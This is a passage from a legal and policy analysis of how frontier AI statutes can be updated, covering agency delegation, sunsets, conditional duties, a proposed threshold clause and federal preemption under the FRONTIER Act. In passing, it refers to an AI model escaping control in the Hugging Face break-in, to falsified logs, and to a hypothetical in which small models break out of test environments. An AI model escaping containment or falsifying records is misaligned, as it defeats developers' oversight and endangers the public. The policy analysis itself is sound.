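Legislators have reasons not to let an agency update a law's definitions. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) describe three barriers to updating in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the expert group whose principles SB 53 endorses. Companies fear large or unpredictable changes that would upset their plans. Legislators fear overreach, such as an agency using a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. And a state agency may lack the staff or knowledge to make the updates.

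They would reduce unpredictability with regular reviews, a set procedure, consistent timelines and adequate notice. To prevent overreach, they would add a purpose clause that limits in advance what can be changed, and list the evidence an agency must consider. They would address weak capacity by choosing a competent agency and giving it money, data and access to experts. The agency should also be able to make urgent changes between reviews.

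These remedies conflict in places. A company can plan for a yearly review but not for an emergency update, and the more tightly a statute limits changes, the less an agency can do about a surprise. The remedies also do little when an agency has enough power but doesn't use it, which is the problem in Brussels. Arnold and Bernardo say the final SB 1047 had no updating provisions apart from an inflation adjustment. They are wrong about the compute threshold, but their warning that legislators tend to drop updating provisions proved right for SB 53.

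### Legal limits on American agencies

A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that this notice-and-comment procedure takes several months to several years. Review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months for the most economically significant rules.

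An agency can skip comments or the waiting period for "good cause", when the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can also issue an interim rule that takes effect at once and collect comments afterwards, though a court may later find its reasons for hurrying inadequate. Congress can shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute. The Commerce Department's quick extension of its chip controls in October 2023 is a poor guide to how fast an AI agency could move, because Congress has exempted most export control rules from notice and comment.

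Courts also limit what an agency can decide. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, which for 40 years had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In the paper's example, the Department of Energy decided in 2010 that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute unclear and deferred to the department, but a court today would choose the better reading itself.

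An agency's definition is more likely to survive a challenge under *Loper Bright* if Congress explicitly grants the power to set it. A statute could authorize an agency to set the number of training operations in the definition each year, and a court would then check mainly that the agency had stayed within its authority and given good reasons. Under a statute like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, an agency that translated "similar performance" into a new compute figure without explicit permission would be more vulnerable, because developers could argue that Congress had never authorized it to do so.

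The non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make law. A statute passes if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. Several justices have wanted a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court declined, six to three, to adopt one. The case concerned charges that the Federal Communications Commission imposes on telecommunications companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The challengers said Congress should have capped the amount. The majority held that the statute gave enough guidance by requiring "sufficient" funding, which meant the agency could collect neither too little nor too much.

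That reasoning fits a threshold that the agency can raise or lower. Congress could require the agency to set it low enough to cover models with certain dangerous capabilities, but no lower. That would limit the agency at least as clearly as the word "sufficient" did.

The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court named it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Suppose an agency has used a compute threshold for ten years to decide which models need a licence, and then a new kind of AI becomes just as capable with little training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that if the agency switched to a capability test to cover the new AI, a court might find that even a broad power to set "technical conditions"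 didn't clearly authorize the switch. The doctrine is more likely to stop an agency from extending a narrow law than from narrowing a broad one, since an agency that exempts harmless models claims no new power.

State constitutions and state procedure, not these federal doctrines, directly limit how California, New York and Illinois delegate power to their own agencies. Some state courts are stricter about delegation than the U.S. Supreme Court.

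### Reviews that end in a report

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's Department of Technology must assess three of the law's definitions every year from January 1, 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, but it cannot change the definitions itself. Each change then needs a bill, a vote in each house and the governor's signature. A change recommended in January 2027 would normally become law no earlier than January 2028.

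The review is also narrow. It covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident", the definition that let OpenAI's July 2026 break-in go unreported. The department may comment on that definition too, but the Act doesn't require it to.

The review is also tilted toward raising the compute threshold. The department must recommend changes that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which will tend to mean a higher threshold as the leading developers use more compute. If a small, efficient model behind the frontier turned out to be dangerous, the department would have to go beyond its main instruction to recommend covering it.

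The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a similar gap. Every three years the Librarian of Congress must consider exemptions from the Act's ban on breaking digital locks, and has granted many. But the exemptions don't apply to the separate ban on distributing tools for breaking the locks, a ban its drafter had aimed at "black boxes". The regular reviews have therefore left that over-broad provision unchanged.

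Evidence on reviews in general is discouraging. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat them as a formality, though reviews work better in some other countries. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) looked at nine federal agencies and found that reviews required by statute usually led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. This suggests that requiring a review won't achieve much by itself. It doesn't show that a legal requirement makes reviews worse, because agencies probably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty.

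### Presumptions and exemptions

A rebuttable presumption lets officials correct the rule for one model without changing it for everyone. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. It can then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, puts the burden of proof on the provider and requires the Commission to reject arguments that lack enough support.

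An alert from a panel of scientists can prompt the Commission to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and the provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider. Together, the presumption and the power to designate can correct a rule that is too broad or too narrow, but only for models that somebody brings to the Commission's attention, and developers below the threshold have a strong incentive not to mention theirs.

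This works well for a few models but badly for hundreds. If a threshold becomes much too broad, every developer has to prepare its own case, and the largest companies can afford the best lawyers. Like a licensing authority, officials also have an incentive to refuse in doubtful cases.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has been available for months without contributing to the relevant risk. This would be quick, but a few months of safe use is weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe would have about a 99.5 percent chance of getting through six months without one. Tests designed to reveal the dangerous capability would be a better basis for an exemption.

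A statute could also cover only models that regulators don't yet understand, so that models leave the category as they become familiar. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this to the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which treats new chemicals differently from those already on an official list. But familiar products are not necessarily safe. In the 40 years before Congress reformed the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency restricted only a handful of the chemicals already on the list, although some were known hazards.

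### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause states what a rule is meant to achieve, so that courts and officials can interpret unclear wording to fit that aim. Such a clause can make the rule broader or narrower. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses for compute thresholds but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether they work.

SB 53 illustrates how far a purpose clause might help. In its findings, the legislature called timely incident reports essential for informing the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". California's officials could have relied on that finding when they decided whether the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the law's definition of a reportable incident left that to their judgment. They couldn't have used it to ignore the words "death or bodily injury" elsewhere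 in the definition. A purpose clause also can't lower a compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

A clause stating which models the threshold should target is more useful as a limit on an agency that can change the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest wording that would allow updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. They would also tell the agency to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no risk. But if a clause targets both the most advanced models and a fixed level of danger, the agency can justify moving the threshold up or down.

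### Sunsets and experimental laws

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The veto points that normally protect an old law from repeal then make it harder to renew. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that lawmakers should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognized risk, because they will know more when they vote again. This applies the option value argument to statutes, and it rests more on theory than on measured results.

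American states have tried sunset laws on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. These laws set end dates for state agencies, including many licensing boards, and required a review before each renewal. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, reported in 1982 that states had abolished nearly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and changed about a third. But *Sunset* (Kearney, 1990) found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews were expensive, the agencies' supporters lobbied hard, and the results disappointed legislators who had hoped for smaller government.

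Sunset reviews have a worse record on occupational licences, the part of their record most relevant to a frontier licence. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, despite sunset reviews. Alabama let its licence for barbers lapse in 1983 and brought it back 30 years later. Licence holders turn up at the review to defend the licence, much as Dickinson's argument about incumbents predicts.

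Congress also tends to renew provisions that have end dates. It put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Frequent renewal doesn't prove that sunsets fail, since Congress may have judged that the provisions worked, but it does mean that an end date doesn't guarantee a serious review.

Sunsets can also end rules that most legislators want to keep. In July 2023 a federal programme for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists expired, two days after a single senator blocked a quick vote on renewing it. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. In Texas in 2017, the state medical board was about to expire because legislators had let the renewal bill die in a fight over other issues. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

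In the worked model, suppose the broad rule expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. If legislators always let an unnecessary rule lapse, it lasts five years instead of twelve, and its expected loss falls from 96 to 40. Suppose also that there is a 25 percent chance they fail to renew a necessary rule, which causes the same loss as a narrow one. This adds 0.2 × 0.25 × (80 + D), or 4 + 0.05D, to the expected loss. The break-even value of D falls from 400 to about 187, so the sunset makes starting broad more attractive. If legislators renew an unnecessary rule half the time, and a renewed rule lasts the full twelve years, the break-even D is about 373. If they always renew it, the break-even D is 560, and starting broad is less attractive than it would be without a sunset.

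A sunset does not by itself broaden a rule that is too narrow. If SB 53 had an end date, its incident reporting requirements would lapse by default. A renewal date does force legislators to return to the subject, and they may then broaden the rule. When Congress renewed a foreign surveillance power in 2024, it widened the range of companies that must cooperate. But that still took a vote to change the law, as it would have without a sunset.

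Experimental laws apply for a limited time to some people or places, so that lawmakers can compare the results with those elsewhere. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that such laws can help law keep up with innovation, provided that lawmakers evaluate them properly and treat people fairly. In a later article, *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), she criticizes many real experiments for their poor methods.

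Well-designed experiments would be hard to run for frontier AI because few firms build such models and a catastrophe is too rare to show up in a few years' data. An experiment could still measure what an audit costs or how many incidents a new definition reveals.

### Duties that start on a trigger

A conditional duty is already law but applies only once a specified event occurs. For example, a statute could require much stronger security for a model's weights if tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The legislature would extend the rule in advance, which could cut N almost to zero. Such a duty may also be easier to pass, because nobody yet knows which company will have to pay.

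In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes building AI statutes out of if-then triggers. He would add sliding scales, under which duties grow with a model's capability, and decision trees, which set out different rules for different outcomes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already made voluntary if-then commitments, but he considers these inadequate because they don't cover every developer and carry no penalties. His article offers no evidence that legislatures can choose good triggers.

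One of his examples is extra unemployment benefits that start when AI causes job losses. The United States has had a general version since 1970, in which extra weeks of benefits start automatically when a state's unemployment is high and rising. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high but was no longer much higher than in the previous two years, so the benefits were due to stop while people still needed them. Congress had not needed to vote on when benefits should start, but it did have to correct the trigger by letting states compare with a third year.

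AI triggers could fail in worse ways. SB 53's duty to report incidents is itself conditional, and three of its four incident categories apply only after actual harm. A trigger based on a capability test would come earlier, but a developer that runs its own test has a reason not to try very hard to bring the capability out. An independent tester would help, as would a backup trigger that doesn't depend on the test, such as a known incident involving another model with similar abilities.

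### Duties that leave the method to the firm

A management-based duty requires a company to have a plan for managing a risk but lets the company decide what goes into it. SB 53's safety frameworks work this way. A large developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, from testing for dangerous capabilities to the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change publicly within 30 days. When a better safeguard appears, a company can adopt it without waiting for the legislature.

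The device corrects what the rule requires but not whom it covers. A developer outside the definition needs no framework, and a harmless developer inside it still has to write one. The device also depends on the company wanting a good framework. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 American states that made factories write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, mostly without requiring them to carry the plans out. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years. The early gains may have come from cheap improvements that managers had not looked for. Frontier developers already study their own risks, so a duty to write a plan may teach them less.

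Flexible duties can also leave companies unsure what they have to do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a provider to decide who owns each systemic risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides independent assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this part of the code that includes a detailed checklist. Companies will probably welcome the checklist, but if they come to treat it as the rule, the duty will lose much of its flexibility.

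### A threshold clause that can move both ways

The outline below shows how a US federal statute could combine several of these devices. The numbers are illustrative, and the outline is for a statute that imposes duties to test models, report the results and report incidents, but does not require a licence.

1. **Purpose.** The threshold identifies models that may have a dangerous capability listed in this Act. It does not aim to follow the largest models.
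2. **Starting point.** The duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
3. **Yearly update.** By June 30 each year, after a 45-day comment period, the agency shall set the threshold at its best estimate of the least training compute that could produce a listed capability. It may multiply or divide the previous number by up to five, and must keep it between 10^24 and 10^27.
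4. **Evidence for an increase.** Before raising the threshold, the agency shall publish test results showing that the models it would release lack the listed capabilities.
5. **Default.** If the agency misses the deadline, the threshold falls by half.
6. **Individual models.** On written findings, the agency may exempt a model above the threshold or cover one below it for a year. If it has not answered an exemption request after 90 days, the developer need only report incidents until it does.
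7. **Enforcement and fallback.** State attorneys general may also enforce the duties. If a court strikes down an update, the previous threshold returns.

Congress used a default like this in 1984. It was tired of delays at the Environmental Protection Agency, so it banned land disposal of hazardous wastes from set dates unless the agency wrote treatment standards first. The agency largely met the deadlines.

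**Faster technology.** Suppose training methods improve 5.3-fold a year, the top of the range given earlier, and a listed capability takes 10^26 operations today. After two years it would take about 3.6 × 10^24, and a diligent agency could have lowered the threshold close enough, to 4 × 10^24. After three years it would take 6.7 × 10^23, but the clause doesn't let the agency go below 10^24, so Congress would have to act again. If the agency had done nothing, the default would have lowered the threshold only to 1.25 × 10^25 by then, almost 19 times too high. If methods improved 1.8-fold a year, the slowest estimate, the same default would be slightly too low.

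The clause works less well if training compute stops being a useful measure. The agency could cover individual models for a year at a time, but it couldn't adopt a different measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the supercomputer controls relied on MTOPS for nearly seven years after it had stopped being a useful measure. This clause could lead to a similar delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating the trigger will be easy even for an agency with the power to do it, which is one reason they prefer to regulate companies.

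An agency that opposed the law could try to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 in its first year. That is about the size of the largest training run known in July 2026, so the law might then cover no known model. The agency would first have to publish evidence that the released models lacked the listed capabilities. A court could reject weak evidence, but that might take a year or more. Doing nothing wouldn't help the agency, because the threshold would then fall.

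The agency could also keep the threshold unchanged and stop enforcing the law, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Courts have mostly refused to review such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1985. The clause therefore lets state attorneys general enforce the duties, as Congress already does for children's online privacy. The attorneys general would still struggle without the agency's technical staff and confidential reports.

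An agency hostile to AI companies could lower the threshold to 10^24 within three years and cover many more models. The companies would have to test and report, but the agency couldn't stop a release. The 90-day limit would prevent the agency from ignoring requests for exemptions.

A developer that challenged the number in court would have a weak case under *Loper Bright*, because the statute explicitly gives the agency power to set it. A non-delegation challenge would be little stronger, because the clause has a stated purpose, a formula and a numerical range, which is more guidance than the Supreme Court required in *Consumers' Research*. A major questions challenge would also be difficult as long as the agency changed only the number, which is partly why the clause doesn't let the agency choose a new measure.

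The developer's best argument would be that the agency's estimate was unreasonable. Experts disagree about how much compute a dangerous capability requires, so a sceptical judge would have ample grounds to agree. If the developer won, the previous threshold would return and the rest of the law would stay in force. But after losing, the agency might update the threshold only when the evidence was overwhelming.

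## How does federal preemption affect later correction?

States have made nearly all the changes to American frontier AI law so far. For example, New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits. Congress could stop states from making further changes by preempting state law, which means displacing it with federal law. How much that would matter depends on which state laws Congress displaces and what it puts in their place.

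### Floors, ceilings and gaps

A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force, while a ceiling overrides those stricter rules too. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling.

If a federal rule sets a floor and turns out to be too narrow, any state can add to it. One large state may be enough, since developers release the same models everywhere. Under a ceiling, only Congress or an agency it has empowered can act. As an invented example, suppose Congress has a 10 percent chance of closing a gap in any year and each of five active states has a 20 percent chance. The average wait would be ten years under a ceiling but about 1.4 years under a floor, because the chance that Congress or at least one state acts in a given year would be about 70 percent. The real difference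 would be smaller, because states copy one another and hear from the same lobbyists, so their chances aren't independent.

When many states can legislate, it is also more likely that one will pass a rule that is too broad, and a federal floor would not prevent that. If a large state required a licence for every frontier model and refused to repeal the requirement, developers across the country might have to comply, and a federal ceiling could be the quickest remedy. But a ceiling also makes federal rules that are too narrow harder to correct.

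Federal preemption makes correction hardest when it blocks state rules on matters that federal law leaves unregulated. For example, if federal law requires incident reports only from developers of very large models but forbids states to require them from any AI developer, nobody can require a report about a small model until Congress changes the law.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted state AI regulation with almost no federal rules to replace it. Hung (2026) quotes the clause, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

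Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order alone can't preempt state law, so it put pressure on states but left their statutes in force.

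On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years.

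On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the frontier rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. This is much narrower than the June draft's preemption of laws on development, but the new clause has no expiry date.

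### Gaps in the bill as introduced

The word "new" in Section 9(b) is ambiguous. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which implies that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, says it takes precedence over "new state laws". That could leave the existing laws in place. Under that second reading, California could keep SB 53 but probably couldn't widen its definition of a reportable incident, the part of the law that failed in July 2026.

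The bill would largely make up for that failure. Its own definition covers losing control of a frontier model even if no one is hurt, so developers would probably have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Preemption is a bigger problem for smaller models. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. The mismatch is clearest for incident reporting, because the preemption clause covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". For disclosure and audits, the clause refers to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, so a state could argue that its disclosure and audit rules for smaller models are outside the clause.

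The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could update the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks every year. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If a small model proved dangerous, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could require its developer to report incidents. Raising the compute threshold would release more developers from federal reporting while still protecting them from state reporting rules.

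*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill makes the preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections, for instance as compelled speech, states might still be unable to replace them. The post suggests that adding one sentence to the bill would fix this. A similar gap could occur at the start, since large developers would have a year to publish frameworks but the preemption would not be delayed. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

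### A new risk in year one of a three-year ceiling

Suppose Congress enacts the June draft on January 1, 2028. In July 2028, researchers find that small models, distilled from larger ones and trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, are breaking out of their developers' test environments. The federal duties don't cover these models, and states couldn't regulate how they are trained or tested, because the draft reserves the regulation of development to the federal government.

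| Who could respond | What they could do | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Adopt safeguards voluntarily | July 2028 |
| Commerce Department | Extend the federal definition, if its power to update definitions reaches that far | Mid-2029, if rulemaking takes a year |
| Congress | Amend the Act | Whenever it has the votes |
| State legislatures | Regulate how businesses use the models | January 2030 |
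| State legislatures | Regulate how developers train and test the models | January 2031, or 2032 if they can't pass a bill before the ceiling expires |
| Courts | Award damages under ordinary state law | After someone has been harmed |

The state dates follow California's usual timetable, in which a bill introduced in January 2029 would take effect in January 2030. Without the ceiling, rules on training could also start then, so the ceiling delays them by one or two years. The worked model's yearly losses are 20 from the missing rule and an expected 100 from catastrophe, so the delay adds about 120 to 240 to total losses.

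In this example, the Commerce Department could act six months before the states, provided it chose to and its rule survived in court. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes the power that would make this possible, which is the power to update key definitions. Under H.R. 9925 as introduced, the department couldn't lower the threshold and the states' wait would have no end date.

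For a model above the threshold, the FRONTIER Act could allow a much faster response than any legislature could provide. If the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then issue renewable 90-day orders. This power would cover only risks that fit the bill's definition of a catastrophe, which sets the same minimums for casualties and damage as the state laws.

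### The case for one national standard

Technology companies mainly object to the cost of complying with rules that differ by state. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include large technology companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's warning that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. One of his examples was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve that conflict, because it leaves the protection of minors to the states. His concern about small businesses is also less relevant to frontier AI rules, because few small businesses train frontier models.

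CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. CCIA has an interest in the result, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate predates both federal proposals and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what companies spend on the differences between three nearly identical frontier laws.

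Supporters also argue against delaying a national standard. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." This is plausible, since every new state law gains defenders and companies build their compliance programmes around it. But waiting also had a benefit, because the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law.

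A better argument for federal law is that it could make weak duties easier to correct than they are under state law. In July 2026 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft's safety provisions the best federal framework anyone had proposed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) explains that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, they may come to prefer the least demanding ones, and the state would struggle to stop this without a new statute. California can't require more of xAI, which he says complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework. Under a federal law, the Commerce Department could raise the minimum by regulation.

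Bullock also argues that only the federal government could handle serious national security risks, and that it should therefore start building the expertise now. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to in effect force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. He sees this as an example of what happens when officials have to improvise.

### What the states would lose

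Bullock nevertheless concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was so broad. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than the legislature's label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots would be at risk if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

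On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act. Trahan's office disagreed about the extent of the loss, saying states could still regulate the use of AI and enforce general laws on civil rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

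Bullock was more worried about laws that states hadn't yet written. He expected legislatures to pass rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, because models would be more capable by then. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so preemption might leave the country with a 2026 framework indefinitely. He would accept preemption that replaced state transparency, audit and reporting laws with robust federal versions. The FRONTIER Act moved a long way toward that, which addresses much of his complaint about breadth but not his complaint about future laws.

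State officials have raised the same objection. State legislators warned in their letter that a freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an earlier proposal for a federal ban on state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). States have an interest in opposing preemption because it reduces their power, but the record since 2025 supports their claim that they act faster than Congress.

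The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, call in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* for a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress." Companies can plan better under a durable law, and a new president would find it harder to discard than Biden's executive order. But the law's mistakes would also be harder to correct.

### Does a three-year sunset answer the objection?

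Trahan's office argued that the June draft's expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject. The date also has an advantage over permanent preemption, because states would recover their powers without a vote if Congress deadlocked.

Congress has made temporary preemption permanent before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from newly taxing internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly, sometimes after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 Congress preempted several kinds of state law on credit reporting until January 1, 2004, and shortly before that date it removed the time limit. It also gave consumers new protections, including free yearly credit reports, so this second case partly supports the sponsors. Because these are only two well-known cases, they show only that a time limit may not hold.

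Renewal isn't certain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that political objections had held up a long-term renewal. The June draft would have extended that law to 2035.

In the earlier example, states could regulate the training of the small models two and a half years after the risk appeared. If the ceiling has a 50 percent chance of being renewed for three years each time it is due to expire, the expected wait rises to five and a half years, which is four years longer than without a ceiling.

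Under the June draft, the federal audits would end on the day the states recovered their powers. This would make renewal more likely, because people who valued the audits would also have a reason to vote for an extension. Companies could offer to accept more audits in exchange for more preemption. If Congress let both the audits and the preemption expire, California could probably enforce SB 53 again, provided it had not repealed the law, but a state that had relied on the federal rules would have no law of its own ready to enforce.

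Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill that the White House opposed, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to H.R. 9925 as introduced, which dropped the time limit.

### The floor proposal after the midterms

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline of changes that would make Section 9(b) a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal Act would survive. The changes would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

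A federal floor would let states fill the gap for small models and correct the federal definitions where they prove too narrow. What states could do would depend largely on how the text defines "more protective". A shorter reporting deadline would clearly qualify, but a state audit requirement with stricter conflict-of-interest rules but less access to company records might not. Courts would also need to know whether to compare individual provisions or whole laws.

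A federal floor would not guarantee companies the uniform rules they want. But Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that the three states can already accept compliance with a qualifying federal standard. A strong federal law could therefore make companies' duties nearly uniform without a ceiling on state rules, and states could still pass stricter rules if the law later proved inadequate.

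Neither version had become law by early December. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) records no action on the bill between July 23, when it was referred to committee, and September 9. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

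The November elections made a ceiling less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI had already rejected the June draft as a basis for talks. Some Republicans also oppose preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy of Texas calling it a "non-starter."

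To pass a federal floor, supporters would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and would then have to persuade President Trump to sign it. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House members. At the panel on December 1, Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. He plans to bring his own bill back in Utah's next session.

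## Which starting rules do the main positions recommend?

Proposals for a first rule on frontier AI range from no new statute to prison for people who build forbidden systems. Their proponents disagree about how dangerous the models are and which mistakes lawmakers could undo. Most of their arguments rest on predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Existing law and the courts

Dickinson would not write a first rule specific to AI. Courts would apply the ordinary law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection to AI companies, and legislators would rarely step in. He takes this default from the libertarian policy writer Adam Thierer, who calls it "permissionless innovation". Under it, people may build and sell a new technology until it demonstrably causes harm, and the law then holds them responsible. Dickinson fears overly broad rules because statutes are hard to repeal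 and nobody can count the products that a bad one prevented.

Dickinson's best argument is that legislatures need more knowledge than courts do and are unlikely to have it. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no authority can collect the knowledge needed to plan for a whole society, because it is scattered among people who often can't put it into words. Dickinson's example is alcohol. Researchers have studied moderate drinking for at least a century and still disagree about whether it is harmful, and a legislature would also need to know how people weigh the pleasure against the risk. He sees little hope that a legislature would do better with generative AI. A court needs to know less because it decides one dispute at a time, after the events, with both sides trying to persuade it.

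Courts can also apply old doctrines to machines that nobody fully understands. In 2013 a federal court let a sudden-acceleration case against Toyota proceed, although the plaintiff's expert could not say for certain which software fault could have opened the throttle. Someone injured by an AI system could argue the same way.

Rinehart, who argues for waiting, says AI would still be regulated in the meantime. He counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other federal documents relevant to AI, and also cites the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. His count doesn't show how many of those documents would stop a developer from releasing a model that could help with a biological weapon.

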